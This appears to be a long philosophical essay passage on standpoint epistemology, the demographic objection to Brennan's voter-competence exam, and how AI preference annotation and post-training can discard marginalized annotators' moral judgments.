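If the team's owners had treated all of this as evidence, they would have needed to ask the objectors what the name had done to them. When a person says the name doesn't bother her, that is good evidence about her but poor evidence about whether it hurts her neighbour. Even if the 2016 poll was accurate and only a tenth of Native Americans objected, that was still many people, and a name can be wrong because of what it does to a minority of those it refers to.

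Giving Native Americans' judgments extra weight would have helped offset the opinions of the many fans who liked the name and had never been called by it. It would not have settled the disagreement among Native Americans, because both sides would get the same extra weight. Under the zetetic method, the owners would look more closely at who had relevant experience. People who take part in tribal ceremonies may have seen more fans mock them, which would be a reason to ask them more questions, or they may have heard the same campaigners and adopted their view. The owners would have to decide which experiences mattered before checking who agreed with them. Otherwise, they could find a reason to favour either side.

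Deference would have helped the owners least. Pearlman and Williams say that when one person's testimony conflicts with a consensus in her group, we should at least suspend belief, and at most adopt the consensus. If the owners had seen only the 2016 poll, they could have used this rule to disregard the objectors. But the poll and the 2020 study together showed no consensus. Pearlman and Williams hold that when equally trustworthy people give conflicting testimony, we no longer have a duty to defer to any one of them, so the owners would have had to use their own judgment.

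They could still have acted on the objectors' testimony without believing it. Changing the name would cost money and disappoint people who liked it, including some Native Americans, but keeping it risked demeaning many others every week of the season. The team dropped the name in 2020, after pressure from its sponsors.

Acting cautiously is harder when each option could seriously harm some members of the group. Borman also thinks that women who wear headscarves are best placed to say whether banning headscarves would be liberating or oppressive. But one of these women may say that a ban would force her out of her job, and another that only a ban would stop her family from making her wear a headscarf. An official can't act on both statements, and he can't learn from either woman's experience how many others are in her position.

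## What moral knowledge would a political competence test screen out?

An official who is unsure about a headscarf ban can ask more women before deciding. Mistakes are harder to correct with a voter exam, because it determines in advance who can vote.

The philosopher Jason Brennan proposed a political competence test in his 2016 book *Against Democracy*. He argues that if jurors dozed through a trial, the defendant could object to their verdict even if it happened to be right. Brennan thinks people have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, since a badly chosen government can also deprive them of their property, liberty or lives. As evidence that electorates are ignorant, he cites research in which most Americans could not identify any congressional candidate in their district, even in election years. So he would let people vote only if they passed an exam, which would probably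 have to cover introductory microeconomics and political science.

Brennan acknowledges that if the United States used an exam of his design today, he would expect those who passed to be "disproportionately white, upper middle- to upper-class, educated, employed males". Surveys support his forecast. Bhatia (2018), in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, reports that Black and Hispanic Americans consistently score lower than white Americans on tests of political knowledge, and that women score lower than men. Some researchers reply that the surveys are badly designed and favour what white Americans happen to know.

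### Estlund's objection

The philosopher David Estlund stated the demographic objection in 2003 and developed it in a 2008 book, where he directs it at John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that education improves people's judgment, but argues that the educated "may disproportionately have epistemically damaging features that countervail" this benefit. Race and class are the obvious candidates. Mill could respond by giving the extra votes to a group of graduates who match the population in race, class and gender, but Estlund thinks even that group might share some distorting feature that nobody has noticed.

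Estlund says only that educated people "may" have hidden features that distort their judgment, and his wider theory doesn't require him to show that they do. On that theory, nobody has authority over other people unless it can be justified in a way acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means those of reasonable people. Knowing best isn't enough, just as a surgeon who knows which operation you need still needs your consent. An objection to rule by the educated can therefore succeed without being true, as long as a reasonable person could hold it. Estlund describes the worry about hidden distortions as "not crazy", and thinks that may be enough.

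Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, endorse the objection outright and give a more general reason for it. Statins reduce people's risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients who were already at high risk. Political knowledge could work in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raises anyone's chance of voting for the better option by ten percentage points. Suppose also that, because of some other difference between the groups, people who pass the exam would have a 50 percent chance without that knowledge, while those who fail have a 65 percent chance. Those who pass then vote correctly 60 percent of the time, so the exam has picked the worse voters, even though knowledge made each of them a better voter.

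Ingham and Wiens don't claim that this would happen. They conclude that we have no reason to expect the people who pass to vote better than the electorate as a whole, and so no reason to take the exam seriously as a practical proposal.

On another version of the objection, giving some groups more power than others is unjust whatever the results. In a passage quoted by Landa and Pevnick (2019), Estlund points out that a majority overrules different people on different questions, whereas under an epistocracy some people are "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". Brennan denies that this insults anyone, because a person can be a bad voter without being worth less as a human being. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he argues that neither version works.

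If the people who passed always made perfect decisions, the objection about results would disappear, but the objection about power would be as strong as before. Similarly, someone may favour an exam for reasons besides better results. *Citizens Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, defends "epistemic constraints on voting" without the usual assumption that only outcomes matter. Showing that an exam loses moral evidence would therefore remove one reason for having it, but perhaps not every reason.

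### What the people who pass would miss

Estlund leaves the distorting features largely unspecified, so his objection is hard to refute but also hard to assess. Standpoint epistemology makes it more specific. In *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, Keeling lists three things that an electorate chosen by Brennan's exam would lose.

A political competence test would screen out some of the knowledge that comes from marginalized standpoints. Keeling gives as examples what the Black Lives Matter movement taught people about mass imprisonment and the message sent by statues of slave traders. Professional politicians would surely pass Brennan's test, yet they had to learn these things from protesters.

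An exam could test some of this knowledge, such as how many Americans are in prison and what proportion of them are Black. But someone who knows the figures may still think that being stopped by the police every month is a minor matter, or see a statue only as part of the city's history. If these are mistakes, they are moral ones, and a multiple-choice test in social science wouldn't reveal them.

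Bhatia adds that privileged people often prefer not to find out, which he calls epistemic avoidance. John, the train passenger in Kinney and Bright's model, avoided information because it might tempt him into a bad gamble, whereas Bhatia's privileged people avoid it so that they can go on thinking of themselves as good. He cites an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, in which one player divided money between herself and another person. When players could see both payoffs, they tended to accept slightly less so that the other person got much more. Another version hid the other person's payoff, but players could reveal it for free by clicking a button. More players took the larger sum for themselves in this version, and most of those who took it never clicked.

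Bhatia expects people to find it easier to avoid the truth outside the laboratory, where it is scattered and they have more to lose by learning it. He imagines Catherine, a white mother who has saved for years to move to a suburb with a good school that hardly any Black children attend. She would prefer integrated schools. But if she thought about what her choice does to other people's children, she would have to give up either the school or her belief that she is fair.

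An exam wouldn't detect Catherine's avoidance, because people can avoid thinking about facts they know. She might answer every question about segregated schooling correctly and then not think about it again until the next exam.

The experiment does not compare privileged people with others, though, and avoiding such facts is probably common. A poor shopper may prefer not to know who sewed her cheap shirt. Bhatia's argument is more persuasive about which facts people avoid than about who avoids them most. People mostly avoid facts about arrangements that benefit them, so voters from one part of society will tend to avoid the same facts.

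The second loss concerns discussion. Mill thought people unfit to vote could still influence voters, so excluding them from elections need not silence them. Keeling and Bhatia doubt this. Politicians and campaigners talk to people whose votes they want, and would have less reason to visit a neighbourhood where few residents had passed the test. Residents who did get a hearing would have an official finding of incompetence against them.

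Bhatia thinks the label would mislead listeners. He imagines a man called Miller, who understands a good deal about economic policy but fails the test because he doesn't know how the government is organized. Miller's knowledge is useful even if he can't describe the legislature, unlike a learner driver's ability to brake, which it makes sense to ignore if the driver can't steer. Yet people who know that Miller failed may discount everything he says about politics, and he may come to discount his own views too.

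The exam could also perpetuate its own errors, because the people who passed would control the schools that prepare everyone else. Bhatia quotes an American legislator who saw this problem after the abolition of slavery. If states could require voters to be educated, he asked, what would stop them from leaving the people they had freed uneducated? Even without malice, the voters would keep their power by leaving bad schools as they were.

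Keeling also argues that the test would reduce diversity, but this is her weakest argument. She agrees with Brennan that a parliament would gain nothing from adding flat-earthers, so the argument depends on the excluded people knowing something useful, which was already her first point. Although the people who pass would be "disproportionately white," in a country the size of the United States they would include many poor people and many Black women. But these would be among the best educated members of their groups, and Táíwò worries that the people who get asked to speak differ from the rest of their groups in the same way.

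### Good intentions and good policies

Brennan has two replies to the charge that his voters would neglect everyone else. One is that people mostly don't vote selfishly. Research suggests that they vote for what they take to be the national common good, so a rich white man who passed the exam would try to help poor Black women too.

Estlund anticipated this, writing that even voters who gave "full and fair weight to the interests of everyone" would be limited by what they knew about those interests. The officials who turned down Carmita Wood could have underrated the harm to her without being selfish, and a voter who wishes secretaries well can make the same mistake.

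Bhatia shows that critics of the exam need not assume that everyone is the best judge of her own interests, as Estlund's reply may seem to. That assumption is doubtful, since people underestimate risks and put off going to the dentist. Other people may sometimes judge your interests better than you do, but only if they talk to you first. A doctor may know which drug a patient needs and still choose badly if she doesn't know that he is terrified of needles and won't come back for an injection.

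Brennan's other reply is stronger. He accepts that people who fail the test may know which outcomes would be good for them. But to vote well, they also have to know which policies would produce those outcomes, and he thinks this takes "tremendous social scientific knowledge". For example, a tenant may know better than any economist what it is like to spend most of her wages on rent, but not know whether rent control would leave her better off in ten years.

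Lenczewska (2021) argues in *Electoral Competence, Epistocracy, and Standpoint Epistemologies* that first-hand experience of disadvantage is a kind of political competence that Brennan overlooks. As Keeling reads her, this competence gives people better knowledge of which outcomes are good, but not necessarily of how to bring them about.

Keeling thinks the moral knowledge of marginalized groups covers both what should change and how to change it. Most people in academic philosophy already agree that the field should have more women, but women in the field know what drives women out, so they are well placed to suggest remedies, such as different reading lists and changes to the format of talks. Disabled campaigners likewise demanded that Congress pass the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and helped decide what went into it.

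In Keeling's examples, the people affected can observe what causes their problems. A woman at a seminar, for instance, can see who interrupts her. But a tenant can't see the flats that nobody builds because of rent control, and the factory workers on the Mexican border couldn't see the decisions in West Virginia that brought them their jobs. So Lenczewska seems right about large economic questions, and Keeling seems right about how an institution treats the people inside it.

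But even policy experts need moral knowledge about means, because a policy can achieve a good aim by wronging people. Suppose a criminologist shows that searching young men on the street reduces knife crime. The men whom the police search every week know something about the harm these searches do that isn't in her data, and voters have to weigh that harm even if she is right about crime.

### Changing who counts as competent

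Some forms of epistocracy are supposed to avoid the demographic objection without changing what counts as competence. In one, which Brennan calls government by simulated oracle, everyone states their political preferences, takes a test of basic political knowledge and reports their race, income and other demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would want if everyone had got full marks.

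The simulation includes poor people, but only by guessing what they would think if they were informed. To estimate what an uninformed poor woman would then want, the statisticians have to look at the poor women who did well on the test. Ingham and Wiens point out that these women may differ from the others in ways the survey doesn't record, such as ambition or the wish to win arguments. So the simulation may replace most poor women's judgments with those of a few unusual ones.

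Lenczewska would broaden the idea of competence instead. She thinks that if an expert council had power over legislation, it should include people with experience of disadvantage as well as people with Brennan's kind of knowledge. She does not ultimately defend epistocracy, and she acknowledges that a council open to both kinds of competence might have to include nearly everyone.

Keeling draws the opposite conclusion and proposes what she calls standpoint epistocracy, which gives power to people with knowledge of oppression gained from marginalized standpoints. She offers the proposal tentatively and in several forms. One is a voting exam designed by community groups. Another, which she thinks is a better place to start, lets nearly everyone vote but adds an upper house of unelected activists, like Britain's House of Lords but with more power, ideally including a veto. People outside marginalized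 groups could join if they had achieved the relevant standpoint, though Keeling expects this to be harder for them. Members would be reassessed periodically in case power had made them lose touch.

One objection to Keeling's electorate or upper house is that it would lose as much knowledge as Brennan's, in this case the knowledge of privileged people. She replies that marginalized people, as "outsiders within," already know much about how privileged people think. They can also commission research from economists, and she expects them to listen to it because they tend to have the humility that José Medina describes. She would leave Brennan's experts off the council because they might talk over everyone else, as such people do elsewhere.

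There is a real danger that experts will dominate the discussion, but a chairman can limit how long people speak. Giving one side the final say is a much larger step. Keeling's confidence that her members would listen also rests on claims about character that are among the least secure in standpoint theory. Lenczewska's council is closer to what worked best in the earlier example, where the hospital consulted the mother but did not let her decide alone.

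### Who would mark the exam?

Situated knowledge would be harder to test than the knowledge in Brennan's exam, which has an answer key. Sunghuttee (2020), in *Social Metaphysics, Situated Knowledge, and Democracy*, argues that much situated knowledge is know-how, like being able to ride a bicycle, which is difficult to test on paper. Driving examiners test know-how by watching people drive, and an examiner could show people a film of an office meeting and ask what was wrong with the meeting. But people disagree about whether a remark was an insult, so the examiner would have to take a side to give a mark, whereas everyone can see whether a learner driver has hit the kerb.

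Keeling recognizes that people could insincerely give the answers they thought the examiners wanted, so she suggests open questions, long answers and detailed scenarios. But long answers favour practised writers. Wood at first called her reasons for leaving her job personal. She might well have failed an exam on sexual harassment that a sociology student who had never had a boss could have passed.

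Long answers also give more power to whoever marks them. White registrars in the American South asked Black citizens to interpret a passage of the state constitution before they could register to vote. The registrars decided whether the interpretation was good enough, and they failed people with university degrees. Keeling's examiners would have better motives, but they too could mistake agreement with their own views for competence. Critics raise the same problem about the achievement thesis.

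Brennan faces the same question before anyone takes the exam, because somebody has to decide what it covers. He suggests that ordinary citizens could do this, since it is easier to say what a competent voter should know than to choose an economic policy. If standpoint theorists are right, saying what a voter should know isn't so easy. In 1974, for example, most voters are unlikely to have put the treatment of secretaries on the list.

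In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) argues that political competence includes moral knowledge of which policies are permissible and the motivation to vote accordingly. He thinks that an exam can detect some of what makes a voter competent, but that epistocrats cannot identify the people who have all of it. His argument counts against Keeling's exam as much as Brennan's.

Keeling's epistocrats would probably share some errors too. She says that there are few ways to be extremely privileged and many ways to be oppressed, so a body of marginalized people would be more varied than Brennan's electorate. That is plausible if its members are chosen at random, but she would recruit from community groups and campaigns, whose members have often read the same books and joined because they already agreed on a lot. Ingham and Wiens make a similar point about Brennan's exam. Since one vote almost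 never decides an election, many people who study politics do so because they enjoy being right, and they tend to read in a biased way. Activists have a nobler reason to study oppression, but that reason also selects for people with firm opinions.

Reasonable distrust, like prejudice, can lead people to make the same errors. Keeling discusses Black Americans' distrust of doctors, which she considers reasonable after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed Black men with syphilis for 40 years without treating them. She is right that such suspicion can help people notice what others miss, but it can also lead them to refuse a vaccine that works. If most members of an upper house had the same well-founded suspicion, they would be wrong together whenever the doctors could be trusted.

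### The same objection to democracy

If a competence test can select people with hidden faults, so can any other rule about who votes. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons (2025) sets aside the version of the objection about unequal power and argues that the epistemic version also applies to democracy. Estlund wrote that people are "inevitably biased by their race, class, and gender". If so, Gibbons says, this is as true of people who would fail Brennan's exam as of those who would pass. Those who would fail may care more about poor people's interests, for example, but be too badly informed to serve them. A diverse electorate may also be too polarized to benefit from its diversity.

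Estlund, Ingham and Wiens all accept that their reasoning doesn't show universal suffrage to be better. Gibbons argues that someone living under an epistocracy would therefore have no more reason to expect better decisions from democracy than we have to expect them from an epistocracy. Mill argued for women's suffrage partly because it would improve society, and an opponent could have replied that women might have hidden faults that cancelled out whatever they knew. The same reply works against proposals to give young people more political power to protect the future, or to make central banks more democratic.

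Gibbons considers two answers. The first is that democracy is valuable in itself. He grants this for the sake of argument but says that good results can sometimes matter more. The second is that democracies have a good record, while epistocracy is mostly untried. He points out that independent central banks are run by experts and seem to do better than more political ones, though he admits that their success lends little support to voter exams. He also thinks the record of democracies in general doesn't show whether a particular reform that gives power to particular people will work.

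His argument is a serious problem for Keeling, because hardly anyone has tried a chamber of activists with a veto, and we can't rule out that its members would have faults that cancelled their advantages. The argument also undermines the claim that the people Brennan would exclude are better voters than those he would let in.

However, it does less to weaken the claim that excluding people loses evidence, which can be true even if the excluded people are worse judges on average. An all-male legislature in 1900 could have learned a lot from women about childbirth and domestic service, regardless of which sex voted more wisely on average.

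But a vote is a poor way to convey evidence. It counts the same whether or not the voter has had the relevant experience, and she can't explain her reasons on a ballot. The argument from lost evidence therefore mainly supports listening to people, and supports giving them the vote only if politicians ignore people who don't have it. Bhatia gives good reasons to think they do, but this is an empirical claim, and Gibbons could fairly ask for data. Historians could compare how often legislators met domestic servants, or debated their working conditions, before and after servants got the vote.

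### Degrees in ethics

People also use credentials to decide who is a moral expert. Suppose a hospital appoints only people with a postgraduate degree in philosophy or bioethics to its ethics panel. This requirement is a competence test too, and the demographic objection may apply to it.

Ingham and Wiens argue that selecting people by competence becomes risky when competent people differ systematically from everyone else and those differences affect their decisions in a way that cancels some of the benefit of their competence. They don't object to letting engineers choose between two designs for a bridge. Engineers may differ from other people in class and gender, but that probably has no effect on which design they think will stand up.

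In this respect, ethics looks more like politics than engineering. People with postgraduate degrees have mostly done well at school and can often leave a job they dislike, so they may find it hard to imagine how frightening it is to contradict a doctor. The benefit of training is also less certain in ethics than in engineering. Engineers clearly know more about bridges than other people do, but in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order in which moral cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

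So the degree is weak evidence of good moral judgment overall, and the hospital should ask what it needs each person for. A philosopher will likely be useful for spotting when a proposed rule contradicts another one, but her degree is much weaker evidence that she can tell how badly a practice wrongs the women subjected to it.

One way to get voters with both training and varied experience is to select them first and train them afterward. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has suggested choosing a random sample of citizens before each election, offering them a course in what they need to know, and letting those who take it vote. Ingham and Wiens think this escapes their objection if nearly everyone chosen takes part, because the voters would then differ from other citizens only in being better informed. In Brennan's version the chosen citizens must also pass a test, so the objection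 applies again, since those who pass may differ from other citizens in more than what they know.

The hospital could likewise draw former patients by lot, pay them for their time and teach them some ethics, without failing anyone at the end. The course would have to be short, and the teacher could pass on her own biases. But a cleaner who took it would still remember what it was like to be a patient there.

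## What is lost when AI training leaves out marginalized people's judgments?

AI companies choose whose moral judgments to use through a series of small technical steps, which makes the choice harder to see than who sits on a hospital panel. A group's judgments can disappear at any step without anyone deciding to exclude the group.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boss keeps commenting on her figure, and the chatbot suggests that she take it as a compliment. Whether a later version gives the same answer depends partly on annotators, the people paid to rate sample answers. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. During post-training, its developers change how it answers, often by making the kinds of answers that annotators rate highly more likely.

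### From annotator to model

A person's judgment can't count in annotation unless somebody recruits her. According to *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), most data annotators work in the Global South, often for very low pay. Many of them are therefore marginalized themselves, but an annotator in Nairobi may know a great deal about insecure work without knowing how an office in Ohio treats its secretaries. Companies also tend to show each answer to only a few people. If one annotator in 20 has the relevant experience and three see the answer, there is an 86 percent chance that none of the three has it.

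Smart and colleagues point out that the company that pays for the labels also writes the instructions, which annotators seldom have a chance to challenge. If the instructions define a demeaning answer as one that contains an insult, a careful annotator will approve the advice about the compliment even if she finds it demeaning. Unlike Carmita Wood, who called her reasons for leaving her job "personal" because she had no better word for them, the annotator may know the right word but have no way to record it.

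The company then removes annotators who seem careless, because some people click through a task without reading it. One common check is how often an annotator agrees with the others. Suppose the cutoff is 75 percent, and 30 of an annotator's 100 items concern sexism. If she disagrees with the others about those 30 and agrees about the rest, she scores 70 percent, and the company throws out all her labels.

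*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several filters for removing spammers from annotation data on fairly subjective tasks. Many were about equally good at identifying spammers, but some were much more likely than others to remove honest people who disagreed. The filters treat erratic answers as a sign of spam, but real spammers were often less random than honest annotators, so a filter can remove honest dissenters while keeping spammers.

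Now suppose ten annotators pass the filter, and two of them mark the chatbot's answer as demeaning. Under majority vote, the answer enters the training data as "not demeaning", the same label it would have received if nobody had objected.

How much evidence this loses depends on who the two are. Suppose that 20 percent of answers like this one are demeaning, and that two of the ten annotators have experience of such treatment. These two mark 80 percent of the demeaning answers and, mistakenly, 10 percent of the harmless ones. The other eight mark 10 percent of both kinds, so their marks carry no information. (The figures are invented, and everyone's errors are independent.) The probability that the chatbot's answer is demeaning then depends on what the company keeps:

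| What the company knows | Probability that the answer is demeaning |
|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | 20% |
| Two of the ten marked it | 34% |
| The two experienced annotators marked it, and nobody else did | 94% |
| Two of the other eight marked it, and nobody else did | 1% |

Averaging would turn the two marks into 0.2, which preserves how many there were but not who made them. If one of the experienced annotators had copied the other, the 94 percent would fall to 67 percent.

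Disagreements like this are common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagree on over 30 percent of the examples in two preference datasets, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of these cases. Yet major public preference datasets use one annotator per example or reduce several people's answers to one label.

Even if the company keeps every vote, the minority's view can disappear when developers tune the model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics of a standard method. Training rewards the model for answers people prefer and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is:

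new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

A higher β means a weaker penalty, so training favors higher-reward answers more strongly. Suppose the original model was equally likely to call the boss's remarks a compliment or to say that the woman could complain about them, and calling them a compliment earns 0.2 more reward because slightly more annotators liked that answer. The tuned model will call them a compliment 73 percent of the time if β is 5, and 98 percent of the time if β is 20. The model can therefore give one answer almost every time even when only a slight majority of annotators preferred it.

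### What happens when developers keep the disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85 percent of the time. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did.

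The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five different ways and tuned seven models on them. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' answers.

| Ratings used for tuning | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

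Keeping every rating therefore reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority vote did. Requiring full agreement may have done poorly because people agreed so rarely that this method left little data to train on. A shortage of data is less likely to explain the gap between majority vote and averaging, because each gives at most one label per response. But each response had only about three raters, who could choose among five scores, so there was often no majority. This may be why majority vote did hardly better than using one person's rating.

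Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating. So at least for toxicity, developers may get most of the benefit by recording how strongly people objected, without tracking who they were. But a low toxicity score doesn't establish good moral judgment, since a chatbot that politely changed the subject whenever a woman mentioned her boss would score well.

Ali and colleagues also tuned models on the ratings of one group at a time, and the results don't clearly favour marginalized people. Models tuned on women's ratings were slightly less toxic, by 0.035, than those tuned on men's. But models tuned on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on Black people's. Anyone who takes the first result as evidence that women judge better has to explain why the second isn't evidence that White people judge better.

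One possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness matches White raters'. Another is that Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, so their ratings may have given the models less to correct. Members of each group also disagreed considerably with one another. Agreement within the groups on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment shows that it matters whose ratings developers use, but it doesn't establish whose ratings are better.

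### Asking annotators to explain themselves

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) studied why people label texts as they do. They asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of two short texts, an advertisement for a secretary's job and one for luxury skincare. The workers then highlighted the passages that had affected their ratings, said which parts of their identity were relevant, and explained why. Five also gave interviews.

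One Black woman at first called a job advertisement very fair. On reflection, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. An ordinary dataset would have recorded only her first judgment. Her case fits the achievement thesis because she already had whatever knowledge her social location gave her but used it only when somebody gave her time to think.

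Two other Black women reacted differently to the skincare advertisement, which promised customers "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One said this line made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. The other objected that the advertisement treated non-white skin as inferior. A dataset that recorded only race and gender would not distinguish the two women. The first may have been describing a feeling rather than judging whether the advertisement was fair, but a rating alone wouldn't show that.

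The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show that reflection generally improves people's judgment. People may also mention their identity because a researcher has just asked about it. The method demands a lot of workers, who spent an average of 32 minutes on the whole task. Some wrote only a word or two, and one man found it upsetting to revisit childhood memories. A company could hardly do this for every label, but it could for the answers annotators disagree on most.

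### When is it a mistake to discard disagreement?

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement can matter even when a question has a right answer. Developers often assume that dissenters on such questions are simply wrong. In the paper's example, several people check an AI system's output for privacy risks. One of them knows about other datasets that a stranger could combine with the output to learn something private. Her colleagues don't know about these datasets and see no risk, so a majority vote discards her correct answer.

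Fazelpour and Fleisher call the general problem "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when some part of an AI system's development unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement or diversity. They don't think all disagreement is relevant, or that every minority view should be preserved. Different perspectives help most when a task is complex or uncertain, or when it requires knowledge that only some people have. They help little with routine work, such as counting the faces in a photograph.

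The benefit of including marginalized people's judgments comes partly from what different people know, as standpoint theorists say, and partly from arguing. People who expect others to disagree prepare more carefully, and a person whose claim is challenged has a reason to look for more evidence. Disagreement is also evidence about how far to trust a conclusion, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. A developer who learns that annotators split eight to two on answers about harassment should be less confident in a model trained on those answers, even without finding out which side was right. To get this last benefit, the developer only has to keep a record of the split.

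Hiring more annotators from a marginalized group may not be enough. If a standpoint is an achievement, the new recruits may not have one, and the developer may wrongly think the problem is solved. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have thought about the issues. But Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries about such representatives, because the people who speak for a group are often its most advantaged members. A developer who consulted only campaigners might never hear from the woman who liked the skincare advertisement, and so would not know how many women agreed with her.

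Fazelpour and Fleisher also want annotators to see one another's reasons and, where possible, discuss them. This would help the privacy checker, whose colleagues could quickly confirm what she said. It is riskier for the two annotators who objected to the advice about the compliment, since eight confident colleagues might talk them out of their objection. After a discussion, people are also more likely to share the same errors. A developer can reduce both problems by recording everyone's judgment before and after the discussion.

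### What a dissenting label can mean

None of this shows that a dissenting annotator knows something. She may have noticed what the others missed, but she may also have different tastes, have read the instructions differently, or have made a mistake.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise, which comes from things like inattention and unclear guidelines, and signal, which arises when people have to rely on their own beliefs and experiences. The distinction is useful, but signal in this sense need not be knowledge. A man who thinks that women enjoy comments about their figures is also relying on his beliefs and experience.

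Carelessness is the easiest explanation to test. A developer can show the annotator the same answer a week later, mixed in with others, and see whether she still objects, because careless mistakes rarely recur.

A developer can ask an annotator what she thought the question was to find out whether she read the instructions differently. One annotator may take "demeaning" to mean that an answer would hurt the user's feelings, and another that it treats the user as less than an equal. They can then give different labels without disagreeing about the answer itself. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a more formal method, in which annotators explain their labels and the explanations are then checked for validity in a second round of judgments. The developer should be careful about "correcting" a different reading, though, because the annotator may have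 understood the word better than he did.

It is hard to tell whether an annotator's objection to a chatbot's answer reflects insight or taste. Someone who finds the chatbot too chatty can accept that other people like it that way, but someone who calls its advice about a boss's harassment demeaning usually thinks the other annotators have missed something, and the developer can ask her what. If she says that women who get this advice put up with harassment for longer, a researcher can investigate whether they do. If she says that the answer treats the boss's behaviour as a favour, the other annotators can reread it with that in mind. If people who hear both sides' reasons tend to move towards her view, that is some evidence of insight. The evidence is better if annotators with similar experience give the same reason without ever having discussed the matter.

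The developer can also change the case so that the boss comments on a man's body instead. If the annotator no longer objects, she should be able to explain why. She may have a good answer, since such comments can affect men and women differently at work, but if she can't think of one, her first judgment deserves less weight.

Statistical methods can do some of this sorting. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a model that separates item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and how particular pairs of annotators agree or clash. In its case study, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently differed, a pattern that random mistakes wouldn't produce. But consistent judgments can still be wrong, and a group of men who all think that complaints about bosses are silly would show the same pattern.

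*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that uses annotators' backgrounds to distinguish real disagreement between groups from spam. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, and it worked about equally well for majority and minority annotators. However, the simulations supplied a true label for each group, so the method can recover what a group thinks but can't determine whether the group is right. It can also fail when too few minority annotators have seen an item.

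Developers can run most of these checks only if they have kept the individual labels and can still contact the annotators. If they have saved only the majority's verdict, they can't tell whether anyone disagreed, let alone whether the disagreement was a valuable objection or a careless click.

### Does the training text already contain these voices?

Developers could reply that the model has already learned from marginalized people. Mary Prince's life story, the press releases about Wood, and many posts by women about their bosses are online. A model trained on all of this may have learned from far more testimony than ten annotators could provide.

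The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race or sex, but real people can't forget these things. A language model has no class or race of its own, but it has learned to represent many people's points of view. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a model might therefore approach impartiality by adding identities together instead of removing them, which he calls a "view from everywhere".

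He offers it as a hypothesis, and lists four reasons why a model might sound impartial:

1. It applies impartial principles, such as protecting whoever is worst off.
2. It averages the opinions in its training text.
3. It repeats the outlook of dominant institutions, such as universities, courts and newspapers.
4. Post-training has rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion.

All four explanations could produce the same paragraph about harassment, so Neuman proposes experiments to tell them apart. Researchers could swap the identities in a case while keeping everyone's circumstances the same. They could tell the model that it is rich or poor, or that it doesn't know which it will be. They could also replace real groups with invented ones like "Orins" and "Belans", or describe a society in which the historically dominant group is now the poorest. A model that applies Rawls's principles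 should protect whoever is worst off, while one that has memorized which groups usually deserve sympathy may not. Researchers could also compare models before and after post-training. If the impartial language appears only after post-training, the fourth explanation becomes more likely.

Neuman doesn't report results from these experiments. Even if a model passed them all, it might still lack what marginalized people know. The officials who turned down Wood's claim could have been perfectly impartial and still underestimated the harm to her.

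The text is also less representative than its size suggests. As Neuman points out, educated and well-connected people write and preserve more of it, and marginalized people may appear mainly in descriptions by outsiders. Developers then filter the text to remove harmful material. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested these filters. The filters removed harmful text but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less well represented. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that filters and guardrails, which screen what goes into and comes out of a finished model, flag too many mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. For example, a woman who describes what her boss said to her may have to repeat his words, and a filter that looks for those words may flag her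 account as well as his remarks.

A model may also lose access to views it learned from the text. Dierking and colleagues tested this with questions about everyday decisions, each of which had two reasonable answers reflecting opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three models to favour one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when the researchers asked for it. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed to identify which answer belonged to which side, though the experiment doesn't show that one failure caused the other.

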